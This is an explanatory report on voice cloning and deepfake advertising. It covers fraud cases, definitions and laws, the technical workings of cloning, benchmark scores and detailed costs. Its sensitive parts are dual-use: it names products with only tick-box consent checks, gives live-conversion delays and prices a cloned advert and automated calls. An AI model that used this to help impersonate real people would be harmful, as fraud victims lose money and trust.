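# Voice cloning and deepfake advertising: what they cost, who can use them and how far they are used

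## What are voice cloning and deepfake advertising?

Voice cloning uses software to make synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Deepfake advertising is paid advertising that uses AI-made or AI-altered sound or pictures to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Both have lawful uses when the person agrees, but fraudsters use them without permission.

One morning in May 2026, a man called Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, and told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded to her like her daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico before she learned that her daughter had been at work the whole time, according to *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026).

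Suspected scammers in Brazil ran Instagram advertisements with deepfakes of the model Gisele Bündchen and other celebrities. Police arrested four suspects around the start of October 2025, in an investigation that found more than 20 million reais ($3.9 million) in suspicious funds, according to Reuters' *Brazilian scammers, raking in millions, used Gisele Bundchen deepfakes on Instagram ads* (2025).

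### Voices, faces and the word "deepfake"

A voice clone is synthetic speech that software makes from a sample of a real person's speech, called the reference recording. Text-to-speech software reads typed text aloud in the copied voice. Voice conversion software changes one person's speech, recorded or live, into another person's voice and keeps the words. Text-to-speech suits voice messages and advertisements, while live conversion lets a caller answer questions in the copied voice.

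Researchers disagree about what "voice cloning" covers. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the term only for copying a specific person's voice with a text-to-speech system, which excludes voice conversion. Other work cited in the survey uses it for any technology that generates speech imitating a particular speaker. The wider sense is more useful for discussing fraud and advertising, because listeners usually cannot know which method produced the speech.

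Whose voice software can copy depends on how long a reference recording it needs. If a clone needed hours of clean studio speech, only actors, broadcasters and politicians would have much to worry about. Azzuni and El Saddik set the range for few-shot cloning at a few seconds to five minutes of speech, because more than that is hard to get in real life. In zero-shot cloning, the model needs only a short clip and no further training on the new speaker. Arshad cites tests by the security firm McAfee in which three seconds of speech gave a clone with an 85% match to the original speaker. That figure is a score of likeness, not the share of relatives who would take the clone for the real person. Researchers often measure likeness as speaker similarity, a score that a voice-recognition network computes from two recordings.

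A face swap puts one person's face on another person in a video and keeps the original performer's expressions and movements. Lip-sync software changes only the mouth, so that footage of a real interview seems to match new words. An AI avatar is a computer-generated presenter, which may copy a real person or be invented. Fraudsters can combine fake visuals with a voice clone, as they appear to have done with the Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf. In *We have to be able to hold tech platforms accountable for fraud*, Wolf (2025) recalled that a former colleague alerted him in March 2025 to a fake Martin Wolf on Instagram who gave investment advice, which Wolf said he would never do. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both AI-generated visuals and voice clones among the alleged means of the fraud.

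The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning" and "fake". *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) dates it to November 2017, when a Reddit user named "deepfakes" opened a forum for pornographic videos that put celebrities' faces over the performers'. The word usually means AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. A recording of a cloned voice saying words its owner never said is therefore a deepfake, even without a picture.

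European Union law uses "deepfake" more widely. Under the EU's AI Act, a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist, such as a realistic presenter invented by a company. Content can be a deepfake even if nobody intends to deceive, but whether it counts depends partly on what the likely audience expects. Mice arguing about cheese in a cheese-maker's advertisement are not a deepfake, but cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news are, as is an AI-generated product picture that makes the goods look better than they are.

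A count of deepfakes under the European definition will therefore be higher than a count of impersonations. The narrower meaning is better for tracking impersonation. Under that meaning, a deepfake advertisement is a paid advertisement that uses a deepfake of a real person, with or without that person's consent.

### From speech synthesis to cloning in seconds

Machines could produce speech long before they could copy a particular person's voice. At the New York World's Fair in 1939, Bell Labs showed the Voder, which produced speech sounds when a trained operator played its keyboard. Many later text-to-speech systems, including the early voices of Siri and Alexa, joined fragments of recorded speech, so each new voice required new recordings. In September 2016 the London company DeepMind described WaveNet, a neural network that learned from real speech to generate sound waves directly. Two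 months later Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a prototype that could imitate a person from about 20 minutes of speech. The free website 15.ai, which opened in March 2020 and offered the voices of fictional characters, was named after its creator's statement that 15 seconds were enough to clone a voice. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a text-to-speech model that imitates an unfamiliar speaker from a three-second recording. Azzuni and El Saddik note that it also preserves the speaker's emotion.

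### Three kinds of advertisement

People often run together three sorts of advertisement that differ in whose face or voice appears and in whether that person agreed.

The Brazilian group's advertisements were deepfakes made without consent, and Rijo says the anti-wrinkle kit they advertised did not exist. A deepfake advertisement can also sell a real product. A shop that faked Bündchen's endorsement of a face cream would be using her likeness without consent even if every buyer received the cream.

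A licensed likeness may look and sound exactly like a fraudulent one, but its use is covered by a contract that the viewer never sees. An actor might, for example, sell a company the right to clone her voice for a year of radio spots. In the United States, such deals are based on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice and likeness. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining right of publicity* that 35 states had recognised this right by 2020. Rijo also reports that Google requires advertisers to have documented permission before they use a public figure's name, image or voice to suggest an endorsement.

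A deepfake advertisement can need a label even when the person it imitates has consented. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses a deepfake professionally in the EU has had to disclose it to viewers no later than when they first see or hear it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Labelling the advertisement does not replace consent, because the rules on personality rights, data protection and misleading advertising still apply.

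Some AI performers are invented and do not copy a real person. Brands have begun to use AI-generated influencers to promote products on social media, according to a Guardian investigation summarised in PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026). New York law calls such a figure a "synthetic performer", which the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines as one that gives the impression of a human performer who is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The law took effect on 9 June 2026 and requires a conspicuous disclosure in visual and audiovisual advertisements that use synthetic performers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). An advertiser who knowingly omits the disclosure faces a penalty of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each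 later one. California's governor signed a disclosure law for AI-generated actors in September 2026, according to Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*.

New York's act exempts audio advertisements, so an invented voice on the radio needs no label. It also exempts advertisements in which AI only translates a human performer. It doesn't cover a deepfake of Bündchen, because viewers can identify her. She has to rely on other laws, which the act expressly leaves unchanged. The European rule covers both the deepfake of Bündchen and the invented influencer.

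An invented performer can mislead viewers even though it uses no real person's identity. In MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026), a vice-president of the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, pointed out that an avatar cannot have used a product or felt its benefits. An advert in which an avatar tells viewers how well a cream worked on its skin, for example, describes an experience that nobody had.

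### Hosted services and open-weight models

Who can make these advertisements, and what checks they face, depends largely on where the software runs. A hosted service runs the model on a company's computers. The user uploads a reference recording and a text and gets audio back. Every request passes through the company, which can ask for a name and payment, refuse certain voices, keep records that police may later request, and close accounts.

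An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machine, because the developer has released its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The developer may attach a licence that forbids impersonation, but does not see how people use their copies and cannot take those copies back. A third party can also run an open-weight model on a server and sell access to it, in which case the seller decides what checks to impose.

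A company that runs a hosted service can check for consent, but may not do so. A proper check asks for evidence that the speaker agreed, such as a statement that the speaker reads aloud. Arshad describes an assessment of six popular cloning products that the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published in March 2025. Four of the products (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) let the researchers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. Their only barrier was self-attestation, in which users ticked a box to declare that they had the legal right to clone the voice. The makers of the other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

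The difference also affects how well use can be measured. A hosted company knows how many customers it has and how many clones they have made, though it may not publish the numbers. For an open-weight model, the closest measure is the number of downloads, and a single download could come from a student who never opens the file or a business that generates speech all day.

### Four stages, and the gap between them

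The claim that AI "can clone anyone's voice" may refer to a research result, a product on sale, a common practice or a cause of harm. Each of these stages needs separate evidence.

| Stage | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in a laboratory | A paper or demonstration with a measured result, such as speaker similarity scores or a listening test | A company's plans for a product |
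| Available to the public | A service or downloadable model that outsiders have obtained and found to work | A demonstration of software that outsiders cannot get |
| Used regularly | Counts of users, calls or advertisements over a stated period | A few striking cases |
| Causing measurable loss | Money or other harm from particular frauds, with evidence that a clone or deepfake played a part | Loss totals for fraud of every kind |

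Adobe's VoCo never got past the laboratory stage because Adobe didn't release it. The Consumer Reports assessment is good evidence that voice cloning products are publicly available, since outsiders obtained them and made clones with them. It doesn't measure how many people do the same with bad intent.

Regular use is harder to establish. The AI Incident Database, reportedly drawing on Meta's own data, gives a minimum of 1,700 advertisements impersonating Wolf, which reached more than 970,000 users in the EU alone. These figures cover one campaign on one company's platforms, and they do not show how many people believed the advertisements or paid money as a result.

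Attributing a loss to a voice clone or deepfake requires proof that money was taken and that the clone or deepfake helped to take it. In the Martinez case, the evidence for a clone is Del Mastro's certainty that she heard her daughter, but a terrified parent might mistake a stranger's sobbing for her daughter's. In the Brazilian case, the evidence is weaker for the amount lost than for the use of a deepfake. The country's anti-money-laundering agency identified 20 million reais in suspicious funds, which may not all have come from people who saw a deepfake.

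Deepfake video calls can also cause large losses even if they are rare. In 2024, fraudsters used deepfakes to pose as the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup on a video call, and a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), as Arshad recounts.

The important gap is between what the software makes possible (the first two stages) and how often people use it and what their victims lose (the last two). Lawful advertising can narrow this gap by increasing use without increasing losses. The gap may also look wider or narrower than it is, because much of the evidence on fraud comes from victims. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that Arshad cites, 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. That figure misses clones that victims never suspected and includes ordinary impostors that victims mistook for clones.

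## How does software copy a voice or a face?

Cloning software learns from thousands of hours of other people's speech how voices differ, then uses the reference recording to steer its output towards one voice, so a few seconds can be enough. King (2026) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that the description of a speaker that software extracts from such a short sample would not be enough to rebuild the voice, but it can guide a model that can already produce that voice or a similar one.

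### One sentence from text to sound

Suppose a company has licensed an actor's voice and wants a recording of her saying "The meeting has moved to ten on Thursday". *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao that can generate the sentence in her voice from a short reference recording.

A network called a speaker encoder first reduces the reference recording to a voice embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes how the speaker sounds. The developers trained the encoder on pairs of recordings in which the same person said different things. The embedding therefore has to capture the voice the two recordings share and leave out the words.

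The software then splits the sentence into short pieces of text and passes them, with the voice embedding, to a generator that produces speech tokens. A speech token is a number that identifies an entry in a fixed catalogue of brief speech sounds. *PilotTTS* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model with a catalogue of 6,561 entries. Each token in that model covers 40 milliseconds, so a three-second sentence becomes 75 tokens.

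Another generator turns the tokens into a mel-spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has in each band of pitch at each moment. Confucius4-TTS uses 80 bands. This generator also receives a second voice embedding and the mel-spectrogram of the reference recording. Finally, a decoder called a vocoder converts the grid into a sound wave, producing a recording of the actor's voice announcing a meeting.

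### Predicting the next token

The generator that produces speech tokens works like the language model behind a chatbot, with speech tokens as its vocabulary. Call the text x, the voice embedding e and the speech tokens y₁ to yₙ. The model builds up the probability of the whole sequence one token at a time:

p(y | x, e) = p(y₁ | x, e) × p(y₂ | x, e, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, e, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

During training, the developers treat the tokens of a real recording as the right answer and adjust the model to minimize −log p(y | x, e). The correct next token adds 0.69 to this total if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

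To produce speech, the software draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same sentence comes out a little differently each time. The model must also predict when to stop. King describes this as a common source of error, with speech breaking off before the end of the text or speech-like noises continuing after it. To deal with such failures, developers often generate several versions and use other software to filter out the bad ones.

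### Flow matching

The mel-spectrogram comes from a different method, flow matching, which turns random noise into a finished grid by small steps. In training, the developers take a real mel-spectrogram m₁ and a grid of random noise m₀, and mix them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

mₜ = (1 − t) m₀ + t m₁

The direction from the noise to the real grid is m₁ − m₀. A network v receives the mixture, the value of t and the conditions c (the speech tokens and the information about the voice), and has to predict that direction. The objective is to minimise the average of

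| v(mₜ, t, c) − (m₁ − m₀) |

Suppose the noise in one cell of the grid is −0.4 and the real value is 0.8. A quarter of the way from noise to real value, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. When the software makes new speech, it has no real grid, so it starts from fresh noise and follows the direction the network predicts, which takes 25 steps in Confucius4-TTS. If the network predicted 1.2 every time, each step would add 1.2 ÷ 25 = 0.048, and the cell would move from −0.4 to 0.8.

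Confucius4-TTS also computes the direction without the conditions and exaggerates the difference between the two results, which moves the output closer to the requested words and voice. According to King, token prediction suits the order and rough shape of speech, while flow matching suits its fine detail.

### Measuring likeness and errors

To score likeness, researchers feed the reference recording and the clone to a voice-recognition network, which produces an embedding of each. Speaker similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

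similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings are long lists of numbers, but this example uses two numbers for each. Suppose the reference recording gives a = (3, 4) and the clone gives b = (5, 0). Then a · b = 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15, each embedding has length 5, and the similarity is 15/(5 × 5) = 0.6. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

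For accuracy, a speech-recognition program transcribes the clone and researchers compare the transcript with the original text:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the text

If the program transcribes the actor's sentence as "The meeting moved to tent on on Thursday", the transcript has one deletion ("has"), one substitution ("tent" for "ten") and one insertion (the extra "on"). The original sentence has eight words, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Some errors come from the recognition program, so even recordings of real people have an error rate above zero.

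### VALL-E and the three-second claim

The claim that three seconds of speech are enough to copy a voice goes back to Microsoft's VALL-E. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* that models from 2018 could already do this when the speaker resembled those in the training data. VALL-E, trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, could also copy speakers who were not in its training data.

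VALL-E had no separate voice embedding. An audio-compression network turned the reference recording into tokens, with 75 moments per second and eight tokens for each moment, so three seconds became 1,800 tokens. Of the eight, the first gave a rough version of the sound and each later one corrected what the earlier ones had missed. VALL-E then continued the sequence as if the same speaker had gone on talking. With r for the tokens of the reference recording and cⱼ for the new tokens in layer j, the model was

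p(c | x, r) = p(c₁ | x, r₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, r) × … × p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, r)

One network produced the first layer token by token. Another filled in the remaining seven, each in a single pass over the whole sentence.

On recordings of audiobook readers, VALL-E's clones scored 0.580 for speaker similarity, as measured by a neural network. The best earlier system scored 0.337, and two real recordings of the same person scored 0.754. Listeners rated the clones' likeness at 4.38 out of 5, against 4.5 for real speech, though only six people did the rating. On a second collection with more varied accents, listeners' ratings were 3.81 for the clones and 4.29 for real speech. Three seconds of recorded speech was enough for a likeness, but ten seconds gave a closer one, raising the similarity score on the second collection from 0.382 to 0.484.

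Microsoft's follow-up, *VALL-E 2* (2024), claimed the first zero-shot system to reach "human parity". King rejects that claim because it rests on listener ratings from many separate tests, and those ratings depend on which other systems listeners heard in the same test.

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the several directions in which developers have since moved away from VALL-E's design. Some models still rely on tokens alone. Others, such as F5-TTS, use flow matching throughout, which gives high fidelity but makes it harder to produce sound while the sentence is still under way. Hybrids such as Confucius4-TTS and PilotTTS use tokens to plan the speech and flow matching to render it. A newer group predicts continuous values patch by patch instead of tokens, which keeps detail that a fixed catalogue of tokens loses.

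The hybrids also changed which part of the system supplies the voice. When the Microsoft team withheld the reference recording from the network that produced the first layer, similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236. In a comparable test on PilotTTS, Li and colleagues removed all information about the speaker from the token generator, and similarity in English fell only from 0.816 to 0.803. In PilotTTS the tokens mostly determine what is said and how, and the flow-matching stage supplies nearly all of the likeness.

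### Results in 2026

VALL-E's three-second sample is still a standard test condition. Most developers now use Seed-TTS-eval. *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes how this test gives a model about three seconds of an unfamiliar speaker's voice and a sentence to say. The English part has 1,088 samples. The table compares the scores of Confucius4-TTS and PilotTTS with those of FireRedTTS3, one of the models without tokens. Shen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe that model in *FireRedTTS3*. The figures for real recordings come from *JoyVoice* (2025), by the speech team of the Chinese retailer JD.

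| English speech | Speaker similarity | Word error rate | Network that scored similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.734 | 2.14% | WavLM |
| Confucius4-TTS | 0.700 | 1.49% | WavLM-large, as supplied with the test |
| FireRedTTS3 | 0.772 | 1.64% | WavLM-large |
| PilotTTS | 0.815 | 1.50% | Not named |

PilotTTS and Confucius4-TTS are almost equally accurate in English. Their error rates, both measured with the recognition program Whisper, differ by one word in 10,000. PilotTTS scores much higher for similarity to the original voice, but the two scores can't be safely compared because the teams may have measured similarity differently. The NetEase team used the test's own scoring network, while Li and colleagues say only that they compared speaker embeddings.

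The choice of scoring network can change a score considerably. In *JoyVoice*, F5-TTS scores 0.647 with WavLM and 0.742 with another network, ERes2Net. CosyVoice 3, a model from Alibaba, rises from 0.718 to 0.789. A change of network could therefore account for most of PilotTTS's lead of 0.115.

FireRedTTS3 and Confucius4-TTS can be compared more fairly, because both papers use WavLM-large and give the same rival model almost identical scores, 0.753 and 0.752. FireRedTTS3 copies voices more closely but makes slightly more word errors. Its claim to the best average similarity across the test's English and Chinese parts is less certain, because Shen and colleagues compared its average of 0.788 with an early version of dots.tts, and the finished version scores 0.792.

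Some clones now score better than real recordings on both speaker similarity and word error rate, but this is less impressive than it sounds. A person's voice changes from one recording to the next, while a clone can closely match the single sample the test compares it with. Some developers also train their models to score well. Xiang and colleagues reward their model for high speaker similarity, as measured by a voice-recognition network, along with clear words and good sound quality. A clone's low word error rate may partly be due to it speaking more clearly than the volunteers who made the original recordings.

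Which of two systems makes the better copy can even depend on the network used to score them. *CaDiS* (2026) reports scores for its own offline voice conversion system and an older one, Seed-VC. The CaDiS system scores 0.476 to Seed-VC's 0.439 with WavLM, but 0.848 to 0.868 with another network, Resemblyzer.

### Live voice conversion

Voice conversion starts from a caller's speech instead of text. An encoder, which works much like speech recognition, extracts what the caller is saying and removes as much as possible of what identifies their voice. It may do this by estimating how likely each speech sound is at each moment, such as 80% "t" and 15% "d". A decoder then produces those sounds in the target's voice, using an embedding of the target.

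An offline system can process a whole recording before it produces anything. A live system has only what the caller has said so far, so it cuts the speech into short chunks. The delay is the length of a chunk, plus any wait for the sound that follows it, plus the computing time. *TVTSyn* (2026) reports a delay of about 79 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 132 on an ordinary processor. These figures are consistent with a 60-millisecond chunk plus 19 milliseconds of computing on the first and 72 on the second.

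Only the graphics processor is fast enough for live use, although the paper describes both as comfortably so. The other needs 72 milliseconds to process each 60 milliseconds of speech, so it falls further behind with every chunk and would be 12 seconds late after a minute of continuous talk.

Other systems are quicker. *Zero-VC* (2026) works in chunks of 20 milliseconds without waiting for later sound, while comparable models need 40 to 60 milliseconds. Computing adds only about one millisecond on a server's ordinary processor. King cites earlier systems with delays of 24, 50 and 71 milliseconds, and considers 50 low enough for conversation. Seed-VC is slower, with a delay of 466 milliseconds in the *CaDiS* tests, and a phone line adds further delay.

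Converting speech live makes the copy less like the target. King notes that a live system has little or no information about what comes next, so it can only copy the caller's rhythm and make simple changes to the pitch. The result has the target's tone of voice but the caller's timing. Someone who knows the target well might notice the mismatch, but the similarity score may not reflect it because it depends mostly on the physical sound of the voice.

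### Face swaps and lip-sync

The classic face swap uses one encoder and two decoders. The encoder E reduces a picture of a face to a compact description. One decoder, D₁, learns to rebuild pictures of the first person from that description, and another, D₂, learns to rebuild pictures of the second:

D₁(E(first person)) ≈ first person
D₂(E(second person)) ≈ second person

Because both people share the encoder, its description captures what varies in the same way for both, such as pose, expression and lighting. Each decoder supplies one person's features. To swap the faces, the software encodes a picture of the first person and runs the result through the second person's decoder, D₂(E(first person)). The output shows the second person's face with the first person's expression. The software then blends it into the original frame and repeats the process for the rest of the video.

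This method needs many pictures of both people and new training for every pair. Many later systems use a single generator for everyone. A face embedding, which a face-recognition network can compute from one photograph, specifies whose face to produce. This approach is the visual counterpart of zero-shot voice cloning.

Lip-sync software changes much less of the picture. It blanks out the mouth in each frame, and a generator fills the gap using the matching slice of sound and other pictures of the same person. Developers can train the generator on ordinary video, because the original frame shows what the mouth should look like. A second network, trained to detect whether lips match the sound, can penalise the generator when they don't. Everything outside the edited area remains real footage, including the eyes, the hands and the studio.

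### Adding a voice clone to a video generator

Newer models generate a video and its soundtrack together from a written description, but they usually don't let users choose whose voice is heard. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues added this option to a model with five billion parameters in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026).

They fed in the reference recording in two ways. They placed an encoded version of it, 1.2 to 4 seconds long in training, in front of the soundtrack that the model was generating, so that the model could draw on it throughout. They also computed a voice embedding e and used one new layer, W, to turn it into a scale γ and a shift β for the model's internal values h:

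(γ, β) = W(e)
h becomes h × (1 + γ) + β

Every number in the new layer started at zero, so γ and β were also zero, h stayed the same, and the embedding at first had no effect on what the model did. Its effect grew gradually during training. The new layer is small, but the team retrained the rest of the model along with it.

The team tested the model against five other cloning systems on 674 pairs of speaker and text, with 30 speakers. Averaged over three scoring networks, its similarity to the reference recording was 0.041 higher than that of the best competitor. The lead shrank to about 0.025 when the team compared the clones with an average of four recordings of the same person, so part of it came from copying the particular recording. The model's word error rate was 5.76%, against 0.74% to 1.14% for the four competitors that produce only speech. The team attributes the higher rate to occasional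 invented words.

Listeners compared the model before and after the change, without any reference recording, to check that its general quality had survived. They did not judge the clones. The method copies only the voice. A written description still determines the face, so a fake of a particular person would need another way to control the picture.

### Where quality falls

Poor recordings used to be a serious obstacle to voice cloning, but noise now protects speakers less than it did in 2023. Li and colleagues say that models which continue the reference recording, as VALL-E did, perform worse when the recording is noisy or very short. VALL-E also reproduced the echo of the room along with the voice. Developers now train models to handle poor recordings. Xiang and colleagues spoiled their training samples with background noise, phone and Bluetooth microphones, hands over the microphone and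 dropped data, then trained the flow-matching stage to produce clean speech from them.

Strong emotion still makes a clone sound less like the original speaker. When Li and colleagues instructed PilotTTS to express an emotion, its speaker similarity score fell from 0.810 to 0.733. The score of a competing model, IndexTTS, fell from 0.768 to 0.423. Crying, which Deborah Del Mastro believed she heard from her daughter in the Martinez case, is harder to produce than most effects. In a test that measured only whether the effect was audible, PilotTTS produced crying in 61.9% of attempts, compared with 97.6% for laughter.

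Software copies accents poorly because a few seconds of speech contain little evidence of them. King found that VALL-E's published samples failed to reproduce Scottish accents, and says that current speaker encoders capture the physical features of a voice better than its social features. Some models let the user choose an accent separately. PilotTTS, given a sample in Mandarin and set to produce one of 14 Chinese dialects, did so correctly in 86% of cases. The clone then speaks a typical version of the dialect, which may differ from how the person speaks it.

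Performance also varies widely by language. In Thai and Vietnamese, an older ElevenLabs model got more than 73% of words or characters wrong, while Confucius4-TTS got less than 2% wrong, according to figures the NetEase team collected.

Evidence is mixed on whether software makes worse clones of people whose voices are rare in its training data. Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) compared six models in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, using transgender and other gender-expansive speakers and a group they assumed to be mostly cisgender. Sixteen listeners rated the clones' likeness to the original voices from 0 to 100. LinaSpeech, a small model, scored 40 for the gender-expansive speakers and 59 for the other group, and XTTS also did worse for the gender-expansive speakers. Three models did better for the gender-expansive speakers, including F5-TTS, which scored 75 against 68, and one showed no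 clear difference.

The study suggests that training on spontaneous speech instead of read speech may explain the better results. Its listening test included only four speakers from each group, too few to show how such voices fare in general. The study gives stronger grounds for distrusting automatic scores. For one model, Zonos, the first scoring network gave better scores to the gender-expansive group, another gave better scores to the comparison group, and a third showed no difference.

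Long speech is also harder to generate. Shen and colleagues warn that in models that predict continuous values, small errors can build up as the speech goes on, until the tone of voice shifts or the rhythm breaks down. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS can produce up to three minutes in one pass. Conversations between several cloned voices are harder still. The English error rate of *JoyVoice*, which also counts words in the wrong speaker's voice, rises from 3.6% with two speakers to 12.2% with four.

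It is less clear how well a live clone works over a long call. *X-VC* (2026) and *CaDiS* both report live conversion scores on the short sentences of Seed-TTS-eval, which don't measure performance after half an hour of interruptions, laughter and bad reception. *X-VC* finds that conversion is steadier from one chunk to the next when the model can use a longer stretch of speech, but this takes more computing time. A live caller also gets only one attempt at each word, while someone making a voice message or an advertisement can generate ten versions and keep the best.

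## What does a cloned voice or a deepfake advertisement cost?

The software for a 30-second advertisement with a cloned voice and face cost about $7 to $12 in November 2026. Software and telephone charges for 1,000 automated calls in a cloned voice cost about $110. Finding an audience for an advertisement costs more than the software, and the people behind one British campaign of deepfake advertisements paid up to £81, on average, to show each one.

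### Prices in November 2026

The cheapest ElevenLabs plan that includes voice cloning costs $6 a month, or $1 for the first month, according to ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*. It covers about 30 minutes of speech and up to ten custom voices. Customers who connect their own software to the service can instead pay $0.08 per 1,000 characters of text, which take about a minute to read aloud, or $0.04 with a faster model meant for live conversation. Voice conversion costs $0.12 a minute.

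Other companies charge less. HeyGen, which mainly sells AI avatars, charges $15 per million characters of speech, or about 1.5 cents a minute, and $4 per million for a faster version. Its free plan lists one voice clone and, each month, three watermarked videos of up to a minute each, according to HeyGen's *The leading AI video generator*.

Video costs more than speech, and its price varies much more. HeyGen charges pay-as-you-go customers between $0.60 and $7.20 a minute for a "digital twin", an avatar that copies a real person from video footage, depending on the generation of its software. Making the twin costs another $2.13. Lip-sync costs $0.84 a minute for the quick version and $1.74 for the more precise one.

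Subscribers pay much less per minute if they use their whole allowance. HeyGen's $29 monthly plan includes 600 credits, and a minute of video from its Avatar IV software uses 20, so the plan buys 30 minutes at $0.97 each. A pay-as-you-go customer pays $4.83 for a minute of a digital twin made with the same software.

HeyGen also sells video that a model generates from a written description. In full high definition, it costs $0.04 a second for clips of up to 15 seconds and $0.105 a second for longer ones. A continuous minute costs $6.30, compared with $2.40 for four 15-second clips.

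People who run an open-weight model pay for a computer instead of a service. The computing cost depends on the price of the machine and how fast it works:

cost per minute of speech = hourly price of the machine / (60 × speed)

Suppose a machine rents for $1 an hour and generates five minutes of speech every minute. Each minute of speech then costs 1/(60 × 5) dollars, or a third of a cent. HeyGen's lowest price for speech is close to that, at 0.4 cents a minute, and presumably covers the company's own computing costs.

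The low figure applies only to a machine in constant use. Someone who rents the same machine for an hour and generates ten minutes of speech pays ten cents per minute of speech, more than ElevenLabs charges. For a single voice message or advertisement, an open-weight model may save no money.

### Changes since 2023

The minimum price of cloning a voice has risen slightly. ElevenLabs at first let people clone voices for free, but Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reported that it stopped free users from creating custom voices after people on the forum 4chan shared clips that imitated celebrities. By March 2025 the cheapest plan with cloning cost $5 a month, according to ElevenLabs' *API Pricing*, and it now costs $6.

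The price of the speech itself has fallen sharply. In 2024, ElevenLabs charged $99 for 500,000 characters, enough for more than eight hours of speech. The same amount now costs $40, or $20 with Flash, a fast model. Part of the fall came in a single round of cuts, which ElevenLabs employee Mulliner announced in *We’ve lowered API & Agents pricing and introduced pay as you go*. That round lowered the price of Flash from 11 cents to 5 cents per 1,000 characters, and it has since fallen to 4 cents.

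Some video prices have risen and others have fallen. The table compares HeyGen's pay-as-you-go prices in November 2026 with those it published in April, converted from per-second to per-minute prices.

| HeyGen product | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar IV video from a photograph, per minute | $6.00 | $2.31 |
| Avatar IV video of a digital twin, per minute | $6.00 | $4.83 |
| Translated video with lip-sync, quick version, per minute | $3.00 | $0.81 |
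| Making a digital twin | $1.00 | $2.13 |
| Video that an AI agent plans and makes from a prompt, per minute | $2.00 | $5.82 |
| Speech from the Starfish model, per minute | $0.02 | $0.12 |

The price for subscribers has hardly changed over a longer period. In November 2025, HeyGen sold 300 extra credits for $15, or $1 per minute of Avatar IV video. A minute now costs $0.97 on the $29 plan. The video may be better for the same money, but its price has not fallen sharply, as the price of speech has.

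### A budget for a 30-second advertisement

Suppose a company wants a 30-second video of an actor speaking to the camera in her own cloned voice, and she has agreed. It can alter her lip movements in footage it already has to match the new words, or build a digital twin of her. The first column below shows the cost of the first option with HeyGen's precise lip-sync, and the second shows the cost of a digital twin with HeyGen's most expensive avatar software. Both include a month of the cheapest ElevenLabs plan that offers voice cloning, but not the actor's fee.

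| Item | Existing footage | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Voice clone and 30 seconds of speech | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Making the digital twin | None | $2.13 |
| 30 seconds of video | $0.87 | $3.60 |
| **Software** | **$6.87** | **$11.73** |
| 21 minutes of work at $20 an hour | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Showing the advertisement | $104 | $104 |
| **Total** | **about $118** | **about $123** |

The first bill would be slightly higher than the software figures, because HeyGen sells pay-as-you-go credit in amounts of $5 or more. A company that bought $5 of credit for $0.87 of lip-sync would have $4.13 left. A second advertisement that month would need no new clone or twin, so its software would cost $0.87 or $3.60.

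The 21 minutes of work come from a test in which Fenimore Harper, a British media research firm, made fake news clips before the 2024 general election. The first clip cost £0.96, according to the firm's *Red Team Report*. Up to ten voice clones and 30 minutes of audio cost one dollar, or about 80p. Thirty seconds of lip-synced video in standard definition cost another 16p and took 80 seconds to generate. The firm edited the clips to hide faults such as blurred mouths and lips that fell out of sync with the sound.

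That 2024 lip-sync cost about 40 cents a minute, less than half of HeyGen's lowest price now. The two prices come from different companies whose services probably differ in quality, so they don't show that lip-sync has become more expensive. But a crude deepfake was already very cheap to make in 2024, and later price cuts could save its maker at most about 40 cents a minute.

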